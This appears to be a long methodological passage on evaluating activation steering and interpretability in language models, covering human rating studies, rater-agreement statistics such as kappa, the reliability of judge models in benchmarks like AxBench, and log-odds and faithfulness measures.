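An easy test can also exaggerate how well people understand a unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine models. People who saw photographs as examples were right about 80% of the time when the two test images came from the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the models, the team then chose test images from the 99th percentile of activation rather than the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. Participants had learned what the unit's strongest responses looked like, but this helped them little in predicting its behaviour on slightly less extreme images. A label for v could fail in the same way if the researcher checked it only on her most formal and least formal emails.

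In simulatability experiments, people try to predict the whole model's output. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 participants to study heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove the model's decision. Participants first saw images with the model's answers and the heatmaps. They then predicted its answers on new images without heatmaps, so that an explanation could not simply give the answer away. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps that marked eye-catching regions but carried no information about the model. The score for a method is

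utility = accuracy after training with heatmaps / accuracy after training without them

The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background. The best heatmap method raised average accuracy over three sessions from about 62% to 82%, a utility of 1.34. Uninformative maps scored 0.95, so just having something extra to look at did not help. On a leaf-classification task, the best methods reached 1.13. On a set of photographs, half of which the model had misclassified, no method beat 1.00. Standard automatic measures of how faithful a heatmap is to the model did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

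The same design would suit steering. People could read pairs of unsteered and steered notes, some with the label "formality" and some with a decoy such as "length", then predict how v would change new notes. If they predicted as well with the decoy as with "formality", the researcher would have no evidence that they had learned anything specific to formality.

### Ratings of steered text

Studies of steered language models have mostly asked people for ratings. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions at eight strengths, including zero, on 19 prompts. Each of 190 people read the 48 replies to one prompt in random order. They rated every reply from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility, so they could not tell from the form which emotion the researchers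 were aiming for.

Between no steering and the strongest steering, the average rating for the target emotion rose from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear, from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust, and from 0.91 to 3.10 for anger. It did not rise for surprise. Comprehensibility began to fall somewhere above a steering strength of 0.15. The ratings are good evidence that steering was effective for five of the six emotions. The study compared steered text only with unsteered text, so it can't show whether a prompt would have done better.

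People also noticed changes that an automatic emotion classifier mostly missed. They saw more disgust and sadness when the target was anger, and more sadness when it was fear. The classifier's scores for non-target emotions generally stayed flat or fell, although it also detected the extra disgust in angry texts. As with length and formality, whether these changes are side effects depends on how one defines the target.

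*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares a new way of computing steering vectors with three others and with no steering. Twenty-three people rated 296 replies from 0 to 2. They saw each reply alone and rated its fluency, then saw the instruction and rated relevance, then saw the target concept and rated how strongly it was present. They could not go back to earlier ratings, so knowing the concept could not affect the fluency rating. The new method averaged 1.01 on a combined score, and no other method averaged above 0.66.

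The instructions to raters partly determined this result. Successful steering often makes a concept appear where it seems out of place, and raters tended to mark such replies down, so the researchers told them to ignore whether the concept belonged. This makes sense for measuring efficacy, but a reader who finds islands mentioned in an answer about tax may reasonably think the steering has gone wrong.

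### Agreement between raters

Suppose two people each judge whether 100 steered notes are formal, and they agree on 90 of them. That sounds reliable. But if each says "yes" to 90 notes, they would often agree by luck. Answering independently, they would both say "yes" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of notes and both say "no" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters filled:

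κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The low value reflects a real problem, because each rater called ten notes informal but only five of those notes were the same. If each had called half the notes informal, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8.

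In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers judged whether explanations of 40 SAE features were plausible. They agreed on 37 of the 40 (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826. This implies chance agreement of about 57%, so their verdicts were much less lopsided than those in the example. Their agreement was well above chance, but it was only about plausibility, and two specialists who share ideas about what features look like can agree on a wrong explanation.

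Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost every item gets the same rating, as happened with fluency in the study by Xenos and colleagues, where 77% of replies got the top score. They reported Gwet's AC2 instead, which assumes less chance agreement when ratings are concentrated in one category. For the 100 notes, its simplest form puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which gives (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.88, compared with a kappa of 0.44 for the same judgments. Kappa is the better guide for finding the few notes that failed, and reporting the raw counts would let readers calculate either coefficient.

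Raters agreed least on whether the concept was present, which is the rating that shows whether the steering worked. AC2 for that rating was 0.51, compared with 0.78 for fluency, and raters gave identical scores in 55% of cases on a three-option scale.

### Blinding and authors as raters

A rater who hopes that v works may call a steered note formal when someone else would call it neutral. Psychologists call this an expectancy effect. The usual remedy is to blind the raters by hiding which condition each item came from.

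*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an Anthropic paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, reports an experiment in which an annotator scored SAE features and neurons, the network's own units, on a rubric without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, and features scored substantially higher. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. They also found that a feature's label fitted its strong activations better than its weak ones, much as in the experiments on image classifiers. These results support the labels, but the annotator didn't judge what happens when someone changes a feature.

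The paper also examined features from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The researchers could make little sense of the features that responded to more than a single token. Anyone who knows the weights are random may stop looking for a pattern sooner, so blinding matters for this comparison too.

Raters can sometimes guess the condition despite blinding, because strong steering often produces repetitive text. A separate problem is that raters may know the target concept. In the study by Xenos and colleagues, raters did not know which method had produced a reply, but on the last screen they knew which concept to look for. Diallo and colleagues avoided this by asking about all six emotions every time.

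Authors are hard to blind, because they may recognise the output of a method they have worked on for months. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the authors each compared 200 pairs of outputs. Their preferences broadly matched a judge model's, but with smaller margins. This is weaker support than the same result from outsiders. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead used feature ratings from 16 students with no specialist knowledge, with the stated aim of reducing author bias.

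Who the raters are matters less when every item has a right answer. Two of the authors took the 2021 test with covered photographs to show how well motivated experts could do. They may have wanted the synthetic images to help, but that could not make a wrong choice count as correct.

### How many people, and at what cost

A study needs enough units, prompts or concepts as well as enough people, because its results also have to generalise to new units, prompts or concepts. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated both numbers in advance for their 2023 study of nine image models. They wanted to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two models, which they estimated from a pilot to be 0.67 standard deviations. For a 95% chance of detecting it at a significance threshold of 0.01, they needed about 86 units per model. They wanted 30 answers per unit, to estimate each unit's accuracy with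 a standard error of about 0.1, and gave each person 40 trials. Rounding down to 84 units gives a whole number of people per model, 84 × 30 / 40 = 63.

Diallo and colleagues also calculated their sample size in advance, and 190 people were enough to detect a small effect. But their conclusion is about the model, and for that the sample is 19 prompts, with one reply for each combination of emotion and strength.

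They also measured how far one person's ratings can be trusted, using the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the texts. For a single rater it ranged from 0.05 for surprise to 0.43 for disgust. For the average of ten raters it ranged from 0.28 to 0.87. The low values for surprise are partly a result of the failed steering, since raters can't agree on differences that aren't there. A standard formula predicts the reliability of an average of k raters from that of one rater, r:

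reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

To reach 0.8, a study would need about six raters per text for disgust and 13 for sadness, where r was 0.24. Many studies have far fewer. Xenos and colleagues averaged 1.39 raters per reply, and *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a single annotator to validate its judge model. One rating per reply can be enough to rank methods, because errors average out over hundreds of replies, but it is a poor basis for checking individual scores. Xenos and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.19 between human and judge-model scores for fluency. They attribute this mainly to people giving many top scores, but noisy single ratings would lower the correlation too.

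Cost is the main practical objection to using human judgments. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in one old image classifier would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. They also discarded over 40% of their trials, mostly because participants failed checks on attention and care. But few papers make claims about every unit, and smaller studies cost much less. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one explanation method on one task costs about $50. Diallo and colleagues' 190 participants cost £7.50 each, or about £1,400 in total.

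Another objection is that people are biased and easily impressed. A fluent reply may seem more relevant or more formal than it is, and Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood methods they had helped to design. They respond that researchers already measure accuracy with datasets that contain human biases. That defends human studies in general, but it doesn't make a particular rating trustworthy. Study design helps more with that. For example, Xenos and colleagues showed each rater a reply that repeated one sentence three times, and under a preregistered rule excluded anyone who did not give it a 0 for fluency. Prediction tasks protect against this bias better still, because being impressed by an explanation doesn't help anyone predict the model.

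Researchers can also reuse judgments that people have already made. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE features in vision models to concepts that people have marked in images, then checks each match with pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. Reusing the annotations avoids recruiting new participants, and the image pairs test whether the feature responds to the right change. The method can't identify a feature that the model uses if no annotator marked the corresponding concept.

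## Ratings by a judge model

People can rate 296 replies, but a benchmark that compares many steering methods needs far more ratings. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues test about a dozen methods in four settings, with 500 concepts per setting and ten instructions per concept. Testing one method at one steering strength in one setting produces 5,000 replies, each needing three scores. Judge models make this many ratings affordable. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) collected more than 180,000 verdicts from judge models for under $20, roughly what Diallo and colleagues paid two of their human raters.

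### How AxBench scores a reply

The four settings are two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of SAE features in these models. For each concept, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote texts with and without the concept, which most of the methods used as training data. Each method then steered Gemma towards the concept while the model answered ordinary requests from the public collection AlpacaEval.

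GPT-4o-mini was also the judge. It gave each reply its three scores from 0 to 2, for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), or 0 if any of the three is 0

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 1.67. For scores of 2, 2 and 0, the harmonic mean is 0, while the ordinary average is 1.33. A method therefore gets no credit for repeating the concept until the text becomes incoherent, or for writing good prose that ignores the concept.

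Under this formula, a reply with no 0 among its three scores gets a combined score of at least 1. The possible combined scores are 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. So if a method averages 0.2, at least 80% of its replies got a 0 on at least one of the three.

A reply can get the top instruction score without fully following the instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three scores and defines a 2 for instruction as a reply "clearly and directly related to the instruction". A formal note about the late report would therefore score 2 even if it left out the deadline.

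### Choosing the steering strength on half the prompts

Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength separately for each concept. They generate replies to ten instructions at a range of strengths, find the strength with the best average score on five of the instructions, and report its score on the other five.

They split the instructions because choosing a strength and scoring it on the same prompts would inflate its score. Suppose that ten strengths are equally good, and that at each one a reply has a one in three chance of scoring 1.5 and otherwise scores 0, so the true average is 0.5. On five prompts, some strengths will do better than others by luck, and the best of the ten will average about 1.0. Reporting that number would double the method's score without improving the method. On five new prompts, the chosen strength would score 0.5 on average.

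Five prompts are enough to remove this inflation but too few to choose the strength reliably. The selected strength will often not be the best one, and the method will then score lower than it could. Prompting has no strength to choose, so its score isn't lowered in this way.

### Prompting came first

These are the average scores over the four settings for some of the methods. The last column is based on the fact that a reply without a 0 scores between 1 and 2.

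| Method | How it works | Average score | Replies without a 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Puts an instruction to include the concept before the request | 0.894 | 45–89% |
| LoReFT | Learns an edit to the activations within a few dimensions | 0.741 | 37–74% |
| LoRA | Fine-tunes the model through small matrices added to its weights | 0.615 | 31–62% |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns a single direction to add | 0.543 | 27–54% |
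| Difference-in-means | Adds the difference between two average activations | 0.239 | 12–24% |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 8–17% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that prompting outperforms every other method and that SAEs are not competitive. Prompting's average lead over LoReFT comes mostly from the larger of the two models, probably because larger models are better at following instructions. On the 2B model, the two methods nearly tied, with prompting scoring 0.70 and 0.73 and LoReFT scoring 0.70 and 0.72. On the 9B model, prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77.

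AxBench's other test measures how well a direction detects whether a text contains the concept. Difference-in-means, the method that produced v in the formality example, was among the best methods on this test but steered poorly. So v may steer poorly even though it separates formal from informal emails.

Errors by the judge probably don't explain the gap between SAEs and prompting. For the correct SAE average to match prompting's 0.894, the judge would have to have wrongly given a 0 to more than a quarter of all SAE replies while making no such mistakes with prompting. Nobody has reported a judge failing on that scale. The gap between LoRA and ReFT-r1 is much smaller, and a modest bias in the judge could account for it.

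Other evidence for prompting doesn't depend on a judge's ratings. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) steered models to compare things either by size or by kind. Prompting scored highest both for the accuracy of the models' choices and for their agreement with people's choices.

### Better labels for SAE features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrates SAEs because many of the features had bad labels. If a feature is labeled "baseball" but represents something else, steering with it will fail, and the failure is weak evidence about whether SAE features can steer.

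The labels in AxBench came from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features that language models have labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen used labels that people had written for another purpose. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and measured how often each feature was active in each post. They then looked for features that predicted a tag, using a score that is high when a feature is active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed to have little influence on the output, and kept the 50 best matches.

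Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength more carefully. For each match, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, repeatedly using 15 of the instructions to choose a strength and the other five to test it. AxBench also set a separate strength for each concept, according to its own description, though Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one for all features and present setting it for each feature as a change. Their method differs from AxBench's in using three times as many instructions to choose the strength, and different features and labels.

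On several forums, SAE steering came close to the score that LoRA had achieved in AxBench. Prompting remained ahead.

The labels and the choice of features seem to account for most of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their Neuronpedia labels, they got scores much like those in AxBench, so their setup alone doesn't raise SAE scores. The features their method selected still steered better than random ones when they restored the Neuronpedia labels. Some features are therefore better for steering whatever their label, and the better labels help further.

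The comparison with LoRA is less convincing because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, while the SAE scores come from Stack Exchange tags, which are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia labels, which Jørgensen and Hansen attribute to the model understanding simple labels better. LoRA might have improved too if they had trained it on the tags. They did show that carefully chosen SAE features can steer much better than the typical feature in AxBench. That result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that most features don't steer towards the concept on their existing label.

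Jørgensen and Hansen also call the prompting baseline unfair, because the developers trained the model to follow instructions but not to respond to steering. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Their argument is a good explanation of why prompting works better, but someone who wants formal emails still has no reason to use the worse method. The objection is stronger when the purpose is scientific. A researcher who wants to know whether v is the direction the model uses for formality learns little from the success of "write formally", because the prompt could work through v or without it.

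### How well the judge agrees with people

Yang and colleagues report that AxBench checked its judge against only five people, who each rated 30 outputs. The correlation between people was 0.57, and the correlation between the judge and people was 0.58.

The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. That is a reasonable argument for replacing one human rater with the judge, but it doesn't show that either is accurate. With a correlation of 0.57, one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in another's (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Averaging several people's ratings would reduce this noise more than averaging several ratings from the same judge, which tends to repeat its mistakes.

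People don't always disagree this much. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses from language models, and the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. Correlations depend heavily on how much the rated items differ. If half the responses are excellent and half are nonsense, everyone will rank them in roughly the same order, and a judge can get a high correlation just by recognising nonsense. To find out whether a judge can tell a slightly formal note from a neutral one, the researcher has to validate it on such notes, generated at the steering strength she plans to use.

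Other checks on judges of steered text have also been small:

| Source | Who checked | Sample | Agreement with the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AxBench | Five people | 30 outputs each | Correlation of 0.58 |
| *MetaSteer* | One postgraduate student | 50 outputs | Intraclass correlation of about 0.70 |
| *Steering Without Breaking* | Two of the authors | 100 texts | 73–99%, depending on the question |

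*MetaSteer* (2026), which introduces a new steering method, uses a version of the intraclass correlation that ignores constant differences between raters. If the judge gave every output exactly one point more than the student did, the coefficient would still be 1. The extra point cancels out when comparing methods, but it matters if success means reaching a fixed score, such as 5 out of 7 for formality.

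*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared its judge's ratings with human ones. The study steers diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The judge matched the human consensus on 99% of texts for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. Within formality, agreement was much lower for "informal" (55%) than for "formal" (99%).

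If those were the only two answers, about 23 of the 100 texts must have been informal, because 0.77 × 99% + 0.23 × 55% ≈ 89%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then roughly 0.6. The gap between 99% and 55% could greatly affect the results of a steering experiment, and the overall 89% doesn't show it. Suppose the 55% means that the judge labelled nearly half of the informal texts formal. If steering turned 100 informal notes into 100 formal ones, its ratings would show an increase from 45% formal to 99%, a rise of 54 percentage points instead of 100. The same error would make an unsteered model look more formal than it is.

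Jørgensen and Hansen found several replies in their results that were about the target topic, or something very close to it, but got a 0 for the concept. Errors between 0 and 1 change the AxBench score the most. A reply with 2 for instruction and 2 for fluency scores 1.5 overall if the judge gives the concept a 1, and 0 if it gives the concept a 0. They suggest including worked examples in the judge's instructions, which AxBench does not do. They also ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates, who tended to be more generous than GPT-4o-mini on some scores. They found no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

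If the judge wrongly gives a 0 to one in ten good replies from every method, each method loses a tenth of its score. Prompting would lose about 0.09 and SAEs about 0.02. The error narrows the gap between them, so correcting it would leave SAEs further behind.

### Judges that agree on the winner and disagree on the replies

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed test of what happens when the judge changes. They steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise one of four values, such as factual accuracy or social justice, in answers to questions about the climate. Steering towards one value often increased the emphasis on others too, so they developed a correction that removes the overlap between the steering vectors. For each question, a judge model from the Chinese company DeepSeek compared the steered answer with an unsteered one and decided which emphasised a given value more. A method's score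 is the percentage of comparisons that its answers win on the target value, minus the average percentage they win on the other values.

Pan and colleagues also gave 7,200 of these comparisons to GPT-4o. The two judges gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) on 59.2% of them, with a kappa of 0.393. They agreed on 73% of the comparisons where both picked a side.

Despite this, they agreed almost exactly on the best of the nine methods:

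| Method | Score with DeepSeek | Score with GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast vectors, corrected | 15.3 | 15.4 |
| Contrast vectors, uncorrected | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Principal-component vectors, corrected | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| Classifier vectors, uncorrected | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| A different layer for each value | 2.8 | 0.8 |

Contrast vectors are differences between average activations, like v. The classifier vectors come from classifiers trained to recognise each value in the question.

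Averages can agree even when single verdicts don't, because random errors cancel out. Suppose there are no ties and a judge gives the wrong answer on a random 30% of comparisons. If a method truly wins a proportion p of its comparisons, it will appear to win 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p. A method that wins 80% of the time will appear to win 62%, and one that wins 60% will appear to win 54%. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 8, but the better method stays ahead, and with enough comparisons the researcher will detect the difference.

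The argument fails if the errors depend on the method, which may have happened with the classifier vectors. They ranked eighth of nine when DeepSeek was the judge and second when GPT-4o was. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two judges is only about 0.5. Pan and colleagues say the judges "agree closely" at the level of methods, which is true of the winner but overstates the agreement on the other methods. With 50 questions, many of the differences between the middle-ranked methods are also small enough to be noise.

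Pan and colleagues' main conclusion, that the correction improves contrast vectors, held whether the judge was DeepSeek, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini or a small Llama model that they ran on their own computer. It held with Llama even though Llama's verdicts on individual answers agreed only weakly with DeepSeek's (a kappa of 0.353). The order of the middling methods does depend on the judge, and so does anything that relies on single verdicts, such as picking out the answers where steering failed or choosing examples to print in a paper.

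Pan and colleagues also compared the judge with people and found a kappa of 0.51 after leaving out one annotator as an outlier. Excluding a rater who disagrees with the others usually raises agreement, so 0.51 is probably somewhat too high.

Changing the question had as much effect as changing the judge. Pan and colleagues gave DeepSeek 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from corrected steering and one from uncorrected steering, and asked in three ways which answer favoured the target value. DeepSeek chose the corrected answer 40% of the time when asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, 48% when asked which expressed it more strongly, and 66% when told that one answer prioritised the value more and asked which one. A researcher who used only one of these questions could have reported either method as the winner, depending on the question.

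They deliberately balanced the sample by using the main experiment to pick 20 pairs that seemed to favour each method and 10 that favoured neither. The correction also works mainly by reducing emphasis on the other values, which this test ignored. The result therefore doesn't undermine their main finding, but it shows that a 60% win rate in a direct comparison can depend entirely on the wording.

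### Reliability without validity

A judge model that gives the same answer every time is statistically reliable, but its answers can still be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine companies and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges rated ordinary, unsteered replies from AI assistants, drawn from three sets of paired replies. In MT-Bench, human experts had chosen the reply they preferred. In JudgeBench, one reply in each pair is objectively correct. In RewardBench, one reply in each pair is designated as better.

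The clearest example of reliability without validity is a small model, Qwen 3 8B. When Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, its verdicts were almost perfectly stable, with a reliability of 0.992. But it also favoured replies in one position over the other. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen's rate differed from half by 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a similar problem, with a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 12.5 points.

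This could produce a false result in a steering experiment. If the researcher always puts the steered note in the position that Qwen picks more often, steering will appear to win 69% of the time even if v does nothing. Running the judge again will give the same 69%. Swapping the notes and averaging the two results solves the problem, and Pan and colleagues randomised the order for the same reason. AxBench avoids the problem by scoring one reply at a time.

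Good performance on one test also didn't guarantee good performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in AxBench, had a kappa of 0.396 on MT-Bench and 0.325 on JudgeBench, and on JudgeBench it changed its verdict in 38% of cases when the replies swapped places. The best judges in the study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had kappas above 0.8 on JudgeBench but only about 0.5 on MT-Bench. These newer judges are therefore much better than GPT-4o-mini at recognising a correct answer, but only a little better at predicting which answer people like. Yang and colleagues and *MetaSteer* still used GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, in 2026, and replacing it would be an easy improvement.

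Norman and colleagues mainly emphasize the gap between raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, the judges chose the same reply as the experts about 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were 34 to 41 points lower. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible verdicts. That is too low to explain the gap, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78, and the observed values are around 0.48. Most of the gap probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out comparisons that the experts called ties, whereas kappa includes them. The judges seem fairly good at picking the better reply but poor at identifying ties.

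This weakness matters for steering because many steered replies barely differ from unsteered ones. A judge that rarely rates a pair as tied will still pick a winner, and any slight bias toward longer or more elaborate text will decide the close cases.

In the study, the correlation between each judge's verdicts and the difference in length was about 0.01 or less. Norman and colleagues caution that they tested only one set of instructions, which asked for the better reply. Length might still affect a judge's ratings of formality even if it doesn't affect its ratings of quality, so the researcher should test this separately by giving the judge short and long notes that people consider equally formal.

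Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone using a judge report kappa, swap the order of replies, repeat the judgments at least three times, and test the judge on at least two benchmarks. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a judge could meet them all and still rate steered text wrongly, since such text is often repetitive or strange in ways that ordinary replies are not. The researcher therefore also needs human ratings of a set of her own steered notes, to compare with the judge's ratings.

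### Mere mention of the concept

A model steered towards formality might write, "Formality matters in the workplace. Hey, send me that report?" This message mentions formality but isn't formal. A judge that looks for the concept anywhere in the text may still give it a 1 or even a 2.

This problem is more serious for some targets than others. Many of the labels in AxBench are topics, and for a topic such as baseball, mentioning it is most of what steering should achieve. But a vector could make a model mention a style, a personality trait or a value without expressing it. The harmonic mean gives little protection against this, because the note above is fluent and addresses the request.

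The researcher can test for this before she scores anything. She writes some informal notes that talk about formality and some formal notes that never mention it, mixes them with ordinary notes, and gives them all to the judge. If the informal notes that mention formality get higher scores than the ordinary informal ones, she rewrites the judge's instructions, perhaps adding worked examples of the mistake, and tests again on new notes. She should finalize the instructions before the judge is given any steered text, because otherwise she could keep rewriting them until v appears to work.

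### Telling the judge what to expect

The judge's instructions have to name the concept being scored, but they can leave out which reply came from the steered model and that steering should have increased the concept. If the instructions include "this note was steered towards formality, rate how formal it is", the judge may give a higher score because that is the expected result, as a hopeful human rater would.

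*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judge models on a task outside steering, deciding whether two database entries refer to the same thing. It reports that judges anchor on the expected answer when the prompt reveals it. The judges' scores correlated weakly with people's scores (0.23 to 0.41) when the expected answer was "match", and much more strongly (0.78 to 0.87) when it was "no match". The paper notes that this difference doesn't establish anchoring, because people gave all the matching pairs high scores, which left little variation to correlate with.

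The wording Pan and colleagues used to get their 66% poses a milder form of the risk. It states that one answer prioritises the value more, which discourages the judge from considering that the two might be equal.

The remedy is to blind the judge, which is easier than blinding a person because a judge model has no information about the experiment beyond the prompt. The researcher mixes steered and unsteered notes, removes anything that identifies the condition, and allows "no difference" as an answer. She can also ask about several traits at once, as Diallo and colleagues did with their six emotions, so that the prompt doesn't reveal which one she was trying to change. To check whether labels affect the ratings, she can tell the judge that some unsteered notes came from the steered model. If those notes then score higher, the judge is responding to the description.

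### One model as writer and judge

In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini wrote the training texts for most of the methods and the instructions for the prompting baseline, and it also scored the results. *MetaSteer* notes that this arrangement is common in steering research.

A judge model may prefer text that resembles its own. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng whose title states that language models "recognize and favor their own generations". In AxBench, LoRA learned to imitate texts by GPT-4o-mini, which is also the judge, and the SAEs did not, so such a preference would help LoRA and hurt the SAEs. Nobody has measured how much of AxBench's ranking it explains.

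The second problem would remain even if the judge had no such preference. Suppose GPT-4o-mini associates formal writing with long sentences full of "furthermore". It writes 200 emails like that, v captures the difference between them and the informal ones, and the steered notes come out full of "furthermore". The judge then gives the notes top marks because they fit the same standard of formality, and no one checks whether people consider them formal.

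Using one model family to write the training texts and another to judge the results is a partial remedy. Yang and colleagues had a DeepSeek model write the texts and kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In their comparison of 23 methods, no activation steering method beat prompting at balancing the two goals of expressing the concept and leaving everything else intact. Prompting's advantage in AxBench therefore doesn't depend on the same model writing the training texts and scoring the results.

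Two model families can still share a mistaken idea of formality, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Breaking the loop completely requires some material from people. Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from tags that forum users had chosen for their own posts. The researcher could compute v from real emails that people have sorted into formal and informal, and have people rate a random sample of the steered notes. If the judge's scores show a large effect but the human ratings of the same notes do not, she should trust the human ratings.

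## Task scores and tests with a known answer

A program can compute some measures from the model's probabilities or by comparing the model's answers with an answer key. These measures need few resources and no rater. The researcher still has to show that the measure tracks the behaviour being studied, and different measures can lead to different conclusions about the same intervention.

### Log-odds and multiple choice

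Suppose the model is about to write the first word of the note to the colleague. A simple measure of v's effect is how far it moves the model from "Hey" towards "Dear". The log-odds of the two words are

m = ln(p("Dear") / p("Hey"))

and the effect of steering is the change, Δm = m with steering − m without steering. The log-odds equal the difference between the two words' logits, so a program can read them from one run without generating any text.

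Here are two prompts on which v has exactly the same effect in log-odds:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dear" and "Hey" without steering | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.02 and 0.90 |
| "Dear" and "Hey" with steering | 0.63 and 0.28 | 0.08 and 0.80 |
| Change in log-odds | +1.50 | +1.50 |
| Change in the share of "Dear" between the two words | +36 points | +7 points |
| Likelier word after steering | "Dear" | "Hey" |

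If the model always picks the most likely word, steering changes the first note but not the second. Log-odds are useful for finding small contributions, such as that of a single component, which might never change the text on their own. But they compare only two words. If steering moved probability from "Hey" to "Yo", the log-odds of "Dear" over "Hey" would rise, though the note would be no more formal.

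In a multiple-choice test, each question has lettered options, one of which matches the behaviour. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives that option the highest probability. It is coarser than log-odds, and would register the change on the first prompt but not the one on the second. Benchmarks such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, work the same way, with the correct answer as the target. Researchers who steer models use these benchmarks mostly to check whether steering has reduced general ability.

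### How much of a behaviour a circuit reproduces

For a circuit, the usual measure is faithfulness, which compares the circuit on its own with the whole model. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures what is left of the behaviour. One common formula is

faithfulness = (m of the circuit − m of nothing) / (m of the whole model − m of nothing)

where "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. Suppose the average log-odds of "Dear" in letters to ambassadors are 3.5 for the whole model, 0.5 with everything ablated, and 3.1 for the circuit alone. Faithfulness is then (3.1 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) ≈ 0.87, so the circuit reproduces about 87% of the preference.

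An average can hide large errors. If the whole model scores 3 on one letter and 4 on another, and the circuit scores 7 and 0, both average 3.5 and faithfulness is 1, even though the circuit has no preference on the second letter. Computing the error on each prompt before averaging would reveal this. The score can also depend on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model, and, as in the two-unit network, more than one circuit can score high.

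### Multiple-choice success and free text

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that steering could succeed on a multiple-choice question and fail when the model answered the same question freely. They steered Llama 2 towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from its developers. Their method, contrastive activation addition, steers with the difference between the model's mean activations on answers that match a behaviour and on answers that don't. When the steered model had two options to choose from, it authorised a change that made its tone more formal, but without the options it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

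In another example, steering changed the next-word probabilities but not the choice in the text. The researchers steered the model towards preferring quick rewards and had it complete a sentence in which a farsighted person chooses between a new car now and a better one in a year. Without steering, the most likely next words were "option" (39%), "latter" (31%) and "wait" (14%). With steering, "latter" and "immediate" tied at 39%. The model happened to write "latter", the choice to wait, so anyone reading only the output would have concluded that steering had failed. Another sample could easily have produced "immediate".

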